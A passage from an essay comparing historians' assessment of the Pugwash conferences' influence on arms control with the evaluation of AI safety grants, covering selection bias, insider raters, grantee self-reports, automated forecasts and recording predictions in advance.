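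Sakharov wrote the 1982 letter for the anniversary meeting in Canada, but nobody delivered it there, and it reached the West only months later. People who attended could honestly recall the meeting without mentioning his criticism, because they had never heard it.

Memory is a problem even for recent events. Christiansen and Simonen asked people about meetings held up to twenty years earlier. Many of these people had kept no diary and had attended similar talks run by other organisations, so they could easily mix them up. Christiansen and Simonen first built timelines of the meetings from Pugwash's files, then used them to jog people's memories. This probably made the dates more accurate, but it may also have suggested to people which meetings were important.

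More recent work isn't necessarily better documented. Paolo Cotta-Ramusino, who became secretary general in 2002, kept in constant touch by phone, text and email. Christiansen and Simonen could see almost none of this, only the odd email that someone had printed and filed. They found more paper records from before about 2008, when formal letters were still a main means of communication.

### Choosing a case because it succeeded

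Pugwash is one of the most famous examples of Track II diplomacy, and people study it because they think it worked. One reader of the analyst's work, who was writing a doctorate on arms control, worried that someone who studies only the most successful unofficial talks could overestimate how well such talks work, just as someone who studies only lottery winners will conclude that buying tickets is a good investment.

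The analyst replied that this would be a serious problem for a claim about typical dialogues, but the study was about how much good the best ones can do. If a few dialogues produce nearly all the value, it makes sense to look closely at one of them. The analyst accepted that donors also need to know how rare such successes are.

Suppose each dialogue costs $1 million and a great success is worth $100 million. If one dialogue in 20 is a great success, donors spend $20 million to get $100 million of benefit. If only one in 500 is, they spend $500 million for the same benefit. These figures are invented, but they show why donors need to know how often dialogues succeed. Even a perfect study of Pugwash could establish only how much Pugwash was worth, so it wouldn't be enough to decide whether to fund the next dialogue.

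The reply is reasonable, but the size of the effect is harder to learn than it suggests. Cases become famous partly because the surviving evidence makes them look influential. If historians estimated the influence of a hundred dialogues, each with a large error, the highest estimate would probably be too high. So a famous success may also lead us to overestimate how large the effect can be.

A better reason to choose Pugwash is that it was among the largest and longest-running dialogues of its kind, and began when American and Soviet scientists had almost no other way to discuss nuclear policy. Someone could have chosen it for those reasons in 1965, without knowing there would be an ABM Treaty. The doctoral student also suggested comparing it with a similar series of conferences that turned out differently, or listing every major Track II dialogue. Only the list could show how common success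 is. A single case is more useful for learning how scientists influence governments, which the analyst considered the study's main contribution.

Donors' own case studies can have the same problem. Coefficient Giving still commissions them, and describes the research as showing how past funders took calculated risks, built new fields and "stayed the course over many years". Historians are less likely to study funders whose calculated risks failed. Christiansen and Simonen deny picking successful cases. They chose the Middle East and South Asia because Cotta-Ramusino put most of his effort there, which is a good way to avoid selecting by outcome.

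Some evaluations of AI safety grants are less skewed toward success stories than the Pugwash literature. Sempere's 2022 exercise covered all of one funder's larger AI safety grants from a single year, including several that the raters thought nearly worthless.

### Insiders, grantees and software

Sempere's raters were his friends and colleagues, and Richardson worked for the funder under review. Insiders are hard to avoid because few outsiders can judge whether a paper about the inside of a neural network is good. Insiders can be harsh, as the low ratings show, but the bigger danger is that they share the same assumptions. If the whole field is wrong about which research will matter, asking six more of its members will increase agreement without making the ratings more accurate.

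Mark Kramer, who edits the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, used a third of his introduction to the special issue on Pugwash to criticise the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. He called that goal, and the organisations that pursue it, "deeply misguided", but he published the articles anyway. AI safety has plenty of critics too, but its funders don't seem to ask people who reject the whole enterprise to evaluate their grants.

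Grantees who report on their own work are in much the same position as Millionshchikov. They have a reason to exaggerate, because the funder reading the report will decide whether to keep paying them. They may also have to leave out their best results. For example, an advocacy group that privately changed an official's mind could lose the official's trust by boasting about it. The funder can check many of the claims within weeks by asking the people who supposedly used the work. Outsiders usually can't, because they don't see the private reports.

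Automated forecasts are not biased by friendship or flattery, but they miss some evidence. The grant-forecasting software contacted none of the applicants and counted only successes on the public record within about two and a half years.

That test would have given misleading results for Pugwash. The scientists who proposed the "black boxes" in 1962 would have passed easily, because Moscow took up the idea within months, but the boxes contributed little to the 1963 treaty. The American physicists who argued against missile defences in January 1964 would have failed, because two and a half years later the Soviet Union was still building interceptors and there was no public evidence that any Soviet leader had listened. Yet their argument is the best evidence that Pugwash influenced any treaty.

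The decisions that matter most for AI safety are also often confidential. A company may change a model because of an outside researcher's warning and never mention the researcher, or a minister may take an idea from a private briefing and present it as the government's own. Governments usually open some of their files after a few decades, but companies generally don't have to, although lawsuits occasionally force them to release some documents. Historians may therefore find it easier to study what governments did, even where companies made the more important decisions.

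### What historians have and AI evaluators lack

Historians can compare accounts by people who wanted different things. Evangelista could check American memories against files in Moscow, and his readers can compare his account with Kubbig's. Historians also know that the limits on missile defences lasted thirty years and that recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than people had feared. Nobody scoring an AI safety project this year can know which of today's dangers will turn out to be real.

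Historians usually start too late to interview the most important witnesses. Artsimovich and Millionshchikov both died in 1973, the year after the ABM Treaty was signed. As far as anyone knows, nobody had asked either of them to write down his views on missile defences before he met the Americans and again afterwards.

Before an AI safety project begins, evaluators can record what its supporters expect to happen, by when, and how likely it would be without the project. They can also ask a sceptic to do the same. This makes it harder for supporters to claim credit later for whatever happened to go well. Pugwash left a partial record of this kind in the Vienna Declaration, a six-page statement of its aims from 1958. One of its seven sections was about the hazards of bomb tests, so the 1963 test ban treaty clearly dealt with something Pugwash had set out to change. No section was specifically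 about missile defences, which the American scientists took up later.

Recorded forecasts would also show how surprising an outcome was. Once a treaty exists, it can easily seem inevitable. Suppose ten experts on the Soviet Union had estimated in 1963 that there was a 10% chance that Moscow would accept limits on missile defences within ten years. Anyone who now put the chance without Pugwash at 90% would have to explain what those experts had missed, which might be failed Soviet tests they didn't know about. A surprising treaty needs a cause, but forecasts can't show that Pugwash caused it.

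Evaluators can also interview officials and company staff soon after a decision and ask which arguments they had heard and from whom. Historians have occasionally done this too. Weiner's team at MIT began its interviews about recombinant DNA in 1975, the year of the Asilomar conference, which is one reason the arguments among the biologists are much better documented than those among the Soviet delegates to Pugwash.

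People may not speak freely so soon, though. Christiansen and Simonen had to keep some interviewees anonymous for their personal security. Employees of AI companies have jobs to protect and may have signed confidentiality agreements. Some might agree to talk only if the interviewer promised to keep the transcript closed for twenty years. Such a transcript would help a historian in the 2040s but not a funder choosing next year's grants.
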